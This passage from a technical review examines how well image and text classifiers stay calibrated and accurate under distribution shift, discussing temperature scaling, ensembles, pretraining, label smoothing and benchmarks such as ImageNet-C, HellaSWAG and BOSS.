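Differences this small are hard to interpret, because the measured ECE is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated network. Minderer and colleagues sorted 40,000 ImageNet images into 100 bins of 400. In a bin where the true accuracy is 50%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.025, so chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.02. At 95% accuracy, the average gap is about 0.009. Lower accuracy, including a drop caused by shift, can therefore make a network look worse calibrated than it is. Minderer and colleagues found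 that changing the number of bins could reverse the apparent relationship between accuracy and calibration, although their comparison of model families also held for the Brier score and the log-likelihood.

### Underconfident before the shift

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three older networks (ResNet, ViT and Swin Transformer) with three that they call current-generation (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA), though ConvNeXt dates from 2022. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer three were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for ViT.

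The newer networks became better calibrated under shift. On the newly collected photographs of ImageNetV2, their ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older networks' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051. On ImageNet-C, the newer networks' ECE fell as the corruptions became stronger, even though their accuracy also fell.

Hekler and colleagues attribute the newer networks' calibration under shift to two errors that cancel, rather than to the networks recognising unfamiliar images and lowering their confidence. Shift raises confidence relative to accuracy in all the networks, but the newer ones start out underconfident, so the increase offsets that error.

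A made-up example shows how to tell the two explanations apart. Suppose a two-class network gives every familiar image a confidence of 77% but is right on 86% of them. After a shift, its confidence is 68% and its accuracy is 70%. Temperature scaling on familiar images corrects the initial underconfidence with a temperature of about 0.67, which also raises confidence on the shifted images.

| | Familiar images | Shifted images |
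|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86% | 70% |
| Confidence, uncorrected | 77% | 68% |
| Confidence, after temperature scaling | 86% | 76% |

With the correction, the gap grows from 0 to 6 points, whereas it would have stayed near 0 if the network's confidence tracked its loss of accuracy. The gap shrinks from 9 points to 2 without the correction, which makes the network look as though it has adapted to the shift.

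Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth, and it worsened calibration even on ImageNetV2. For ConvNeXt, it still improved calibration on ImageNetV2 and worsened it only on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them.

Cancellation explains only part of this result, however. Confidence drifted less from accuracy in the newer networks than in the older ones, and on the two sets of natural photographs the newer networks had lower ECE even after correction. Minderer and colleagues also found that newer families lost calibration more slowly after temperature scaling. The newer networks seem somewhat more robust, but not by as much as the falling ECE implies.

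The advantage also depends on the training data. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt, BEiT, ViT and ResNet on 10,015 images of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images, ECE rose with the error rate in all four networks, as it had in 2019. On uncorrupted images, the convolutional networks were better calibrated than the transformers on all four medical datasets in the study, the reverse of what Minderer and colleagues found on ImageNet. A developer choosing a network for a hospital should therefore not rely on the ImageNet ranking.

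### Eight tasks with natural shifts

Most of this evidence comes from ImageNet and synthetic corruptions. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks whose test data had mostly shifted naturally.

| Task | Training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 17 classes | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes |
| Photographs, 30 classes | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes |
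| Wild animals, 182 classes | Some camera locations | Other locations |
| Objects, 345 classes | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, drawings, sketches |
| Tumour in tissue samples | Three hospitals | Two other hospitals |
| Chest X-rays, healthy or diseased | CheXpert collection | MIMIC-CXR collection |
| Diabetic eye disease, five grades | EyePACS collection | Two collections from other countries |
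| Breast density, four grades | One mammography scanner | Five other scanners, and another image type from the first |

The study compared six architectures trained from scratch with four fine-tuned general foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad collections of images) and a fifth for medical tasks. The fine-tuned networks were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, whichever correction they received. Size did not explain the difference. Among networks trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated, and a ViT that started from pretrained weights was better calibrated than the same ViT trained from scratch.

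This is compatible with Minderer and colleagues' finding that more pretraining data barely changed calibration on ordinary ImageNet photographs. All of their networks learned from at least the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues compared pretraining with none, often on much smaller datasets, and measured the effect under shift.

### Changing the training loss

Standard training keeps rewarding larger logits after a network has classified the training images correctly. Roschewitz and colleagues compared standard training with three methods that weaken this reward.

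Label smoothing changes the target. Instead of 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, the network trains towards

$$\tilde y_k = (1-\lambda)\,y_k + \frac{\lambda}{C},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $\lambda$ was 0.05. With four classes, the true class has a target of 0.9625 and each other class 0.0125. The loss is lowest when the true class's logit exceeds the others by $\ln(0.9625/0.0125) \approx 4.3$, so making the gap any larger increases the loss.

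Entropy regularisation adds a penalty for low-entropy predictions. Focal loss multiplies the usual loss on an image by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class. With $\gamma = 3$ and $p = 0.9$ the factor is 0.001, so raising $p$ further barely reduces the loss.

Label smoothing and entropy regularisation worked best together, and neither did as well alone. Networks trained from scratch with both, and without any later correction, had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On the two photograph tasks with new subtypes, their ECE was half that of networks trained the ordinary way.

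Once Roschewitz and colleagues corrected the confidence after training, though, no special loss was consistently better than the ordinary one. A developer who plans to use temperature scaling or a similar method can skip the special losses.

### Adding unrelated images to the calibration set

The most effective correction for a single network used images unrelated to the task. Roschewitz and colleagues added about one photograph of a texture for every ten held-out images used to fit the temperature. These photographs have no correct class, so they gave each one a target probability of $1/C$ for each of the $C$ classes. They fitted the temperature to the combined set as usual. The loss on a texture photograph is lowest when the network spreads its probability evenly, which pushes the temperature up.

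The two-class network from the 2019 section gives a sense of the size of the effect. Ordinary temperature scaling lowered its confidence from 90% to 80%, which was its accuracy on the held-out images. Suppose we add ten texture photographs to 100 held-out images, and the network is 90% confident about those too. The best corrected confidence is then the average target for the predicted class,

$$\frac{100 \times 0.8 + 10 \times 0.5}{110} \approx 0.77,$$

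which takes a temperature of about 1.8 instead of 1.6. If a shift lowers accuracy to 60% and leaves the logits unchanged, confidence is 17 points too high instead of 20. The cost is that it is now 3 points too low on familiar images.

Roschewitz and colleagues found this trade-off on five of the eight tasks. Adding the textures gave the lowest ECE and Brier score under shift on every task, for both ordinary photographs and X-rays, but on those five it worsened calibration on familiar data, sometimes by a lot. Roughly 10% was a good amount for most tasks and methods, although the ideal amount varied.

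They also tested whether more sophisticated methods did better. Energy-based calibration gives each image its own temperature, based on

$$-\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

This quantity depends on the overall level of the logits, unlike the softmax probabilities. It is −2.4 for logits of 2, 1 and 0, and 7.6 for logits of −8, −9 and −10, although the softmax probabilities are the same in both cases. The method had included unrelated images from the start. When Roschewitz and colleagues gave the same images to the simpler methods, the differences between methods were no longer statistically significant, and plain temperature scaling was the most consistent across tasks. Density-aware calibration, which adjusts the temperature by how far an image is from familiar ones, clearly helped on mammograms, made some methods worse on tissue samples and changed little on many other tasks.

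This result suggests that adding textures helps because, with a single temperature, it lowers the network's confidence on every input, which improves calibration when accuracy later falls. It deliberately creates the kind of initial underconfidence that Hekler and colleagues observed. In both cases, a large enough shift can push accuracy below confidence and leave the network overconfident.

### Calibrating before averaging

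Roschewitz and colleagues also built ensembles from random groups of three trained networks. The ensembles were better calibrated under shift than single networks, whichever correction they used. Correcting each network's temperature before averaging gave a lower ECE on shifted data than averaging first and correcting the result, but averaging first gave a lower ECE on familiar data in five tasks.

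A property of averages probably explains this. The ensemble's confidence can never exceed the average confidence of its $M$ members:

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\pi_k^{(m)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_k \pi_k^{(m)}.$$

An ensemble that averages its members' predicted probabilities is less confident than its members are on average, unless they all share a most likely class, in which case the two confidences are equal. The ensemble is also usually more accurate than a typical member. If the members are calibrated, the ensemble therefore tends to be underconfident on familiar data.

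For example, three networks might each be 80% confident and 80% accurate on average, while their ensemble is 77% confident and 82% accurate. Correcting the ensemble would raise its confidence to 82%, removing the 5-point gap. If a shift then lowers accuracy by 20 points but confidence by only 10, the ensemble is overconfident by 5 points if the networks were corrected before being combined, and by 10 if the ensemble was corrected afterwards.

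The texture photographs no longer helped ensembles. On three tasks they worsened calibration under shift, and they worsened it even more on familiar data. The members were presumably already underconfident, and averaging their predictions lowered confidence further. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend calibrating each member with ordinary temperature scaling and then averaging. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models treated this way had the best calibration in the study.

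### Can a cheaper ensemble do the same?

Training several complete networks is expensive, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. BatchEnsemble stores one shared weight matrix $W$ per layer and gives each member two short vectors, $r_i$ and $s_i$. The member's weights are

$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^{\top},$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. Each member can thus rescale the rows and columns of $W$ but cannot change its entries independently. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks need 4 million weights, and BatchEnsemble needs 1.008 million.

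*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compares BatchEnsemble with a full ensemble on CIFAR-10. The table gives results on ordinary images and on images with the strongest level of corruption. Disagreement is zero when all members make identical predictions.

| Method | ECE, ordinary | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted | Disagreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
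| Single network | 0.034 | 55.8% | 0.323 | – |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.032 | 54.7% | 0.308 | 0.008 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 57.5% | 0.206 | 0.176 |

BatchEnsemble was hardly better than a single network, and the confidence intervals for the two methods' ECE on corrupted images overlap. The predictions of its members barely differed. In a second experiment, on handwritten digits, the members' weights and predictions were almost identical. The original BatchEnsemble study had reported stronger results with wider networks and much longer training, and Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale.

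The full ensemble had by far the lowest ECE. Its members disagreed more on corrupted images (0.176) than on ordinary ones (0.037), so part of the reduction in its confidence depends on the input, unlike the effect of a fixed temperature. Under the strongest corruption, its confidence still differed from its accuracy by about 21 points.

### Can one larger network do the same?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues argued in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) that a single larger network can reproduce an ensemble's benefits under shift. They argued that an ensemble does better on shifted data because it is more accurate in general, so a larger network with the same accuracy would do equally well.

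The wider networks in the 2019 study brought no improvement, but this does not refute the argument, because they were no more accurate than the originals under medium or strong corruption. Minderer and colleagues found that larger networks keep their calibration better under shift, which supports the argument, but Roschewitz and colleagues found that networks trained from scratch tended to become worse calibrated as they grew.

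If a large pretrained network is available, fine-tuning it may help more than training several small ones. The two approaches can also be combined, since averaging still improved the fine-tuned networks of Roschewitz and colleagues.

### Where ensembles gain little

An ensemble helps only if its members disagree, and on some kinds of data they hardly do. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy trained ensembles of five on linked data such as citation networks, molecules and roads. To compare the gains with those in image classification, they computed how much more probability the ensemble gave to the correct answer than a single network did:

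$$e^{\,\text{NLL}_{\text{single}} - \text{NLL}_{\text{ensemble}}}.$$

In well-known image benchmarks this ratio is about 1.2, a gain of 20%. In the graph classification tasks the gain was below 1%, and it stayed below 3% when Vieira and colleagues shifted the inputs, although the networks made more errors on the shifted inputs. Ensembles of ten gave nearly the same results as ensembles of five.

Their explanation is that each layer of a graph network combines an item's features with those of its neighbours, so linked items tend to have similar predictions. All the members also fit the same training labels, so their predictions agree on the labelled items and can diverge only gradually from one link to the next. If the amount by which two members' predictions differ changes by at most 0.05 per link, it cannot exceed 0.10 on an item two links away from a labelled one.

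Vieira and colleagues turned this into a bound. Let the energy of a set of predictions measure how much they differ between linked items. If every member fits the training labels exactly, the total variance between members satisfies

$$V \le \frac{\rho - E_{\min}}{\lambda}.$$

Here $\rho$ is an upper limit on the members' expected energy, $E_{\min}$ is the lowest possible energy for predictions that fit the labels, and $\lambda$ is small when some items are poorly connected to labelled ones. Smooth predictions keep $\rho$ close to $E_{\min}$, so the members can disagree only slightly. The bound applies to predictions about items within a graph, so it does not explain the small gains on whole molecules.

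Bayesian methods can do better than ensembles on such data. In predicting traffic speeds on a road network, the ensemble had a negative log-likelihood of 2.39, much worse than the 1.37 from giving every road the same forecast. A graph network trained with variational inference scored 1.32. On image data, ensembles have usually done better. Roschewitz and colleagues cite a large 2023 comparison by Seligmann and colleagues, in which ensembling was more effective under shift than any single Bayesian method. Neither approach has consistently done better across different kinds of data, so a developer needs to compare them on the task at hand.

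### Satellite images under cloud

The least encouraging results come from satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into features. Some had learned from satellite or aerial images and most of the others from ordinary photographs. The researchers kept the encoders fixed, trained only a final layer on four classification datasets, and then digitally added clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. The table gives averages for clear images and for the third of five levels of cloud.

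| Encoder's earlier training | Accuracy, clear | ECE, clear | ECE, cloud | ECE, cloud, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite or aerial images | 84.7% | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Ordinary photographs | 83.9% | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

The temperature was fitted on 400 clear images per dataset. The networks were already nearly calibrated on clear images, so the fitted temperatures were probably close to 1 and changed almost nothing. Such a failure is expected when the calibration data don't include the shift, but it is much larger here than in most of the earlier tests. Average accuracy across all 16 encoders fell from 84% on clear images to 34% at this level of cloud and 15% at the highest.

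Performance on clear images was also a poor guide to choosing an encoder. The encoder with the lower ECE on clear images also had the lower ECE under cloud in only slightly more than half of pairs. The accuracy ranking held in about 70% of pairs.

Encoders trained on satellite images were more overconfident than the other group under every type and level of corruption, even though that training should have been an advantage. Lehmann and colleagues found that the features of these encoders changed less when they corrupted the image, which could explain why the final layer's confidence didn't fall enough. They present this explanation as a hypothesis because the two groups also differ in architecture, size and training method, and one satellite encoder with stable features was the least overconfident of all.

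Other repairs helped only partly. Ensembles lowered the ECE at the third level of cloud, but most of it remained. With the Prithvi encoder, the ensemble lowered the ECE by 0.026 at the third level but raised it by 0.027 at the fifth. Each ensemble combined five final layers that used the same fixed features, so it could not capture uncertainty about those features. Full ensembles might do better. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

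These conditions were harsher than those of Roschewitz and colleagues, who mostly used natural shifts and fine-tuned the whole network. Lehmann and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning or adding unrelated images to the calibration set. In the two-class example above, adding such images cut a 20-point gap by 3 points, so a similar gain would leave most of a 40-point gap.

### What a practitioner can rely on

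For image classification, the best-supported starting point is a pretrained network fine-tuned on the task. If there is enough compute for several networks, the evidence favours calibrating each with ordinary temperature scaling and then averaging their predictions. With only one network, adding about 10% unrelated images to the calibration set takes little effort and usually helps under shift. This makes sense if the developer expects a shift and can accept some underconfidence before it happens.

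Accuracy generally matters more than a small difference in ECE when choosing between two networks. Minderer and colleagues compared a network whose error rate was 8 percentage points lower with one whose ECE was 0.009 lower, assuming users could reject doubtful predictions for a fixed penalty. The more accurate network had a lower overall penalty at every rejection penalty they tried, as long as users rejected no more than 70% of the predictions.

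None of these choices guarantees calibration at a new site, and calibration there cannot be confirmed from the ECE on familiar data. A hospital can check by labelling some of its own images. With 200 images and an accuracy near 70%, the margin of error is about 6 points, which is small enough to detect a 40-point gap like the one under cloud but too large to detect a 3-point gap. The hospital can also use these labels to refit the temperature.

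## Do pretrained text classifiers hold up outside their training domain?

Most text classifiers now start from a Transformer, a network that represents each word using the other words in the text. Developers pretrain it on a large general collection of text, typically by having it predict missing words, and then fine-tune it on labelled examples of a task. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether this pretraining helps when the texts change, measuring classifiers' accuracy on new kinds of text and their ability to recognise unrelated text. They did not measure calibration, but another study did that year.

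### Seven datasets and thirteen models

Hendrycks and colleagues trained each model on one source, topic or genre and tested it on another, without adapting it to the new texts.

| Data | Task | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 and IMDb (two datasets) | Is a film review positive or negative? | Short reviews by experts, or full-length reviews by ordinary viewers |
| Yelp | Is a restaurant review positive or negative? | American, Chinese, Italian or Japanese food |
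| Amazon | How many stars did the reviewer give? | Five kinds of clothing, music or films |
| STS-B | How similar in meaning are two sentences? | Headlines, news text (MSRpar), image captions or video captions |
| ReCoRD | What is the answer to a question about a news article? | CNN or Daily Mail |
| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | Telephone calls, face-to-face talk or letters |

The simplest of the thirteen models is a bag of words, which ignores word order. Others start from word2vec or GloVe, which assign each word a fixed vector learned from a large body of text. They combine these vectors using an average, an LSTM that reads the words in sequence, or a convolutional network. Only the word vectors in these models are pretrained. The pretrained Transformers are BERT in two sizes, ALBERT, DistilBERT (a smaller network trained to imitate BERT) and RoBERTa, a version of BERT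 pretrained on more text.

### Large and small losses

The table gives scores on familiar texts, then on shifted texts. Scores on film reviews are accuracy in percent, and scores on sentence pairs are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Training and test data | LSTM, word2vec | Convolutional, word2vec | BERT Base | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 to IMDb | 87.5 → 78.0 | 85.3 → 81.0 | 91.9 → 87.5 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
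| IMDb to SST-2 | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.0 → 83.0 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
| Image to video captions | 75.7 → 38.3 | 81.8 → 62.0 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| Headlines to MSRpar | 66.2 → −1.9 | 67.4 → 9.8 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 91.3 → 75.5 |

The LSTM's accuracy fell 26 points from IMDb to SST-2, while RoBERTa's fell about 3. The LSTM is an extreme case, though, because a convolutional network with the same word vectors lost only 8 points. That network is also a fairer comparison for BERT Base, since the two had nearly the same accuracy on IMDb. BERT Base was 4.6 points more accurate on SST-2, so it had greater effective robustness.

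Pretrained models still performed much worse after some domain shifts. RoBERTa's correlation fell by almost 16 points between headlines and MSRpar. BERT Base transferred well between men's and women's clothing on Amazon but poorly from baby clothing to music.

On restaurant reviews, no Transformer's accuracy changed by more than 2.8 points. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the convolutional network with word2vec never lost more than 2.6 points. Almost all of these accuracies are multiples of 0.2, which suggests test sets of about 500 reviews. The standard error of an accuracy near 92% would then be about 1.2 points, so many of the changes could be due to chance.

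### Harder texts or a weaker model?

As with ImageNetV2, a lower score may only mean that the new test is harder. When BERT Large was trained on CNN articles, it answered 67.2% of questions correctly on CNN but 59.8% on the Daily Mail. When it was trained on the Daily Mail, it still scored higher on CNN (65.5%) than on the Daily Mail (61.2%). The Daily Mail questions were evidently harder for it, whichever source it was trained on.

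A useful check is to train a second model on the new domain and see how well it does there. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, built this into their measurements. Let $S$ be the source domain, where the model was trained, and $T$ the target domain, where it is used. Let the first letter of each pair give the training domain and the second the test domain. Then

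$$\underbrace{SS-ST}_{\text{source drop}} = \underbrace{TT-ST}_{\text{target drop}} + (SS-TT).$$

The last term is the difference in difficulty between the two domains. The target drop is how much performance the model loses because it wasn't trained on the new domain. Readers can calculate both from the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues report.

| Model and shift | $SS$ | $ST$ | $TT$ | Source drop | Target drop |
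|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Large, CNN to Daily Mail | 67.2 | 59.8 | 61.2 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| BERT Large, Daily Mail to CNN | 61.2 | 65.5 | 67.2 | −4.3 | 1.7 |
| RoBERTa, headlines to MSRpar | 91.3 | 75.5 | 86.8 | 15.8 | 11.3 |
| RoBERTa, MSRpar to headlines | 86.8 | 83.9 | 91.3 | 2.9 | 7.4 |

Most of BERT Large's loss on the Daily Mail comes from harder questions. Harder examples don't explain most of RoBERTa's loss on MSRpar, since a RoBERTa trained on MSRpar scored 11.3 points higher there. From MSRpar to headlines, the score fell by only 2.9 points because the headlines were easier, but the target drop was 7.4 points.

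Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 domain shifts with 21 models. RoBERTa Large's average F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and missed cases) for classifying sentiment fell from 95.8 within a domain to 92.8 across domains, though its worst target drop was nearly 20 points. Its average fell only from 89.3 to 87.8 when it had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, but from 73.3 to 49.4 when it had to judge sentiment towards particular aspects of a product, such as a laptop's battery.

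They also found that a model's score in a new domain usually followed the score of a model trained in that domain more closely than it followed the original model's score in its own training domain. A developer therefore needs at least a small labelled sample from the new domain to predict how well a classifier will do there.

### Size, distillation and pretraining data

Hendrycks and colleagues drew three conclusions about what makes a Transformer robust, and the evidence for each is weaker than it first appears.

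They found that larger versions of BERT and ALBERT did not have smaller gaps between familiar and shifted texts. BERT Large lost 24.7 points from headlines to MSRpar, compared with 17.1 for BERT Base. But a larger model can still score higher on shifted texts when its gap is no smaller. On film reviews, BERT Base and BERT Large lost similar amounts, and BERT Large was still about a point more accurate after the shift. Calderon and colleagues later tested more families of models and found that larger ones scored higher in new domains and also tended to lose less, particularly in classification.

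They also concluded that distillation, the process that produced DistilBERT, can reduce robustness. In reading comprehension, DistilBERT's score fell 10.2 points from CNN to the Daily Mail, while BERT Base's fell 6.6. However, the target drops were only 1.9 and 1.5, so nearly all of the gap between the models reflects how much harder the Daily Mail was for each one. Distillation may still do some harm, because DistilBERT lost slightly more than BERT Base on MNLI and was worse at recognising unrelated text.

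The third conclusion, that more diverse pretraining data improve robustness, rests on the finding that RoBERTa usually lost less performance than BERT Large. RoBERTa's developers also pretrained it for more steps and changed how they selected the words to hide, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the data. The amount of text alone is unlikely to explain robustness, because the models that used GloVe were much less robust than BERT even though GloVe learned from about 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and BERT from about 3 billion. Separating the causes would require pretraining the same network in the same way on different collections of text.

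### Recognising unrelated text by low confidence

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether sentiment classifiers trained on film reviews (SST-2) are less confident on unrelated texts. They used the MSP baseline as the OOD score. The unrelated texts came from online discussion groups (20 Newsgroups), image captions (Multi30K), a translation dataset (WMT16) and two collections of sentence pairs (RTE and SNLI).

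The bag-of-words model had a mean FAR95 of 88.4%, which means that catching 95% of unrelated texts also meant flagging an average of 88.4% of film reviews. Guessing would give 95%. On the discussion groups its AUROC was 17%, so it was usually more confident about posts on motorcycles or computer hardware than about film reviews. Length may be part of the reason, since SST-2 reviews are short and a model that adds up evidence from individual words can reach extreme logits on a long post.

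The Transformers did much better. Mean FAR95 was 33.0% for BERT Base, 30.5% for BERT Large and 43.0% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa was clearly the worst of the three by this measure, but their AUROCs were nearly equal, at 88.1%, 88.4% and 88.7% respectively.

To see how this can happen, take one unrelated text and let $F$ be the share of film reviews on which the classifier is less confident than on this text. A threshold that just catches the text will also flag that share of reviews. Ignoring ties,

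$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \text{average of } F, \qquad \text{FAR95} = \text{95th percentile of } F.$$

The average depends on all the unrelated texts, while the 95th percentile depends on the few that get the highest confidence. The table shows two hypothetical detectors with the same AUROC.

| | $F$ for 90% of unrelated texts | $F$ for the other 10% | AUROC | FAR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 9% | 29% | 89% | 29% |
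| Detector B | 5% | 65% | 89% | 65% |

Detector B separates most texts better than detector A but gives very high confidence to a few. RoBERTa's results look similar and depend strongly on the source of the texts.

| Unrelated texts | BERT Large, FAR95 | BERT Large, AUROC | RoBERTa, FAR95 | RoBERTa, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 29% | 87% | 22% | 90% |
| SNLI | 28% | 90% | 29% | 92% |
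| RTE | 29% | 89% | 36% | 90% |
| Multi30K | 23% | 91% | 61% | 89% |
| WMT16 | 44% | 85% | 65% | 83% |

RoBERTa was the better detector on discussion groups, and its high average comes mainly from captions and the translation dataset. Some confident predictions on unrelated text may be reasonable, since a sentence about a disaster does have a negative tone even though it is not a film review. BERT Large is the better choice here if the threshold must catch nearly all unrelated text, but RoBERTa might do as well or better if more misses are acceptable. Even BERT Large would flag about three in ten ordinary reviews to catch 95% of unrelated text. A later section covers newer OOD scores, which use more than the confidence.

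### Calibration on new texts

Neither AUROC nor FAR95 measures calibration. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) measured the calibration of BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks. In the first, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, first on SNLI and then on MNLI. In the second, it decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, first for Quora questions (QQP) and then for tweets. In the third, it chooses the most plausible of four continuations, first on SWAG and then on HellaSWAG, whose wrong answers are designed to fool pretrained models. They compared both models with ESIM, an older network based on LSTMs.

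| Shift | Model | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | ECE, before | ECE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI to MNLI | ESIM | 88.3% | 60.9% | 0.013 | 0.128 |
| | BERT | 90.0% | 73.5% | 0.025 | 0.070 |
| | RoBERTa | 91.2% | 78.8% | 0.019 | 0.036 |
| QQP to tweets | ESIM | 87.8% | 84.0% | 0.037 | 0.084 |
| | BERT | 90.3% | 87.6% | 0.027 | 0.085 |
| | RoBERTa | 91.1% | 86.7% | 0.023 | 0.096 |
| SWAG to HellaSWAG | ESIM | 52.1% | 32.1% | 0.070 | 0.196 |
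| | BERT | 79.4% | 34.5% | 0.025 | 0.126 |
| | RoBERTa | 82.5% | 41.7% | 0.018 | 0.119 |

Every model became less well calibrated under shift. The Transformers had a clear advantage on two tasks but none on tweets, where RoBERTa had the highest expected calibration error (ECE) of the three models.

RoBERTa was less confident on HellaSWAG than on SWAG, but its confidence did not fall as much as its accuracy. The gap between average confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the ECE, so average confidence was at least 80% on SWAG and at most 54% on HellaSWAG. That is a drop of more than 25 points, compared with 41 points for accuracy.

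Temperature scaling helped least where calibration error was largest. It reduced RoBERTa's expected calibration error from 0.036 to 0.015 on MNLI, but only from 0.119 to 0.112 on HellaSWAG. The best temperature for BERT was 0.99 on SWAG and 3.61 on HellaSWAG.

Label smoothing cut RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSWAG to 0.021, but it raised ECE on SWAG from 0.018 to 0.088 and made calibration slightly worse on MNLI. Adding texture photographs to image calibration sets involved the same trade-off.

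### Wrong training labels

Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, challenged the idea that pretraining makes models robust in general. They trained ten models on SST-2 and IMDb after randomly flipping some of the training labels, then tested them on correctly labelled reviews. They concluded that Transformers were less robust to this noise than LSTMs and simpler models.

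The answer depends on how one measures robustness. With 30% of labels flipped, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 88.7%, while that of an LSTM with word2vec fell from 86.3% to 82.9%. RoBERTa lost more but remained almost 6 points more accurate. Mishra and colleagues used a score that rewards small changes in accuracy, so their top-scoring model was one that combined word2vec vectors without an LSTM or convolutional network. Its accuracy fell only from 80.8% to 80.5%, but it was the least accurate of the ten models with clean labels.

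Their summary table also appears to exaggerate the loss. It shows the Transformers falling from 94.3% to 80.4%, but 80.4% matches BERT Base's result in the detailed table, where the three Transformers average 85.7%. BERT Base still did slightly worse than the LSTMs at this noise level, so a pretrained model is not always the safer choice. But the experiment concerns errors in the training labels, so it does not contradict the results on new kinds of text.

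### Were the shifts too mild?

Another objection is that a model trained on one set of film reviews should be able to classify another. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured the similarity of datasets by averaging the numerical representations of their texts and comparing the directions of the averages. The film review datasets SST and IMDb scored 84.6, where identical datasets score 100. This was one of the highest scores among the sentiment datasets they considered.

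BOSS is a harder benchmark, with five tasks and three shifted datasets for each. Its training sets were chosen to be large and varied, and its test sets to come from different sources and cause a large drop in performance. For sentiment, T5-large, another pretrained Transformer, was trained on Amazon reviews labelled positive, neutral or negative. Its accuracy was 90.9% on Amazon, 75.2% on SST, 49.9% on tweets and 47.4% on DynaSent, a dataset that includes sentences people wrote to mislead a classifier.

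Similarity of content did not predict these losses well. IMDb scored only 36.7 for similarity to Amazon, but T5-large reached 92.7% on it. DynaSent was more similar, at 57.3, but caused the largest loss. One reason is that IMDb is easier because it has no neutral reviews. "Neutral" may also mean something different for a three-star review with praise and complaints than for a tweet that expresses no opinion. If so, part of the loss is concept shift. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) notes that OOD is harder to define for text than in other fields, partly because a natural distribution of language is difficult to specify.

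Yuan and colleagues also found that accuracy on familiar text did not always predict accuracy on new text. The relationship was roughly linear for sentiment. But as models improved on MNLI, their accuracy on ANLI, a set of examples written to defeat classifiers, first fell and then rose. ANLI accuracy stayed within a few points of the 33% expected from guessing among three answers, so this reversal is little evidence of how models behave once they have learned the harder task. None of five established methods for improving robustness did significantly better than ordinary fine-tuning.

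Calderon and colleagues argued nearly the opposite about the benchmarks, that difficult test sets make the problem look worse than it usually is. Yuan and colleagues chose the BOSS datasets partly because a model did badly on them, so BOSS shows that large losses remain possible but not how large a typical loss is. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) compared 19 fine-tuned models and found that 14 common shifted test sets were no longer much of a challenge, while ANLI and several others still were. Which of these results is relevant depends on whether a developer expects reviews from another shop or text written to evade the classifier.

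### Fine-tuning or prompting

Instead of fine-tuning a model, a user can put a few labelled examples in a large language model's prompt and leave its weights unchanged. Calderon and colleagues compared the two approaches, taking the prompt examples from either the same domain as the test text or another one. In sentiment analysis, the best fine-tuned model's score fell from 95.5 within a domain to 91.7 across domains, while GPT-4's fell from 95.2 to 94.7. Fine-tuning was still better for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, scoring 89.0 across domains compared with GPT-4's 86.0.

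Prompted models probably show smaller drops because a prompt contains only a few examples, whereas fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to thousands of examples from one domain. Yuan and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models did better than prompted language models on familiar data but worse on shifted data. These language models date from 2023 or earlier, so the size of the difference may not apply to current ones.

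### Evidence from 2026

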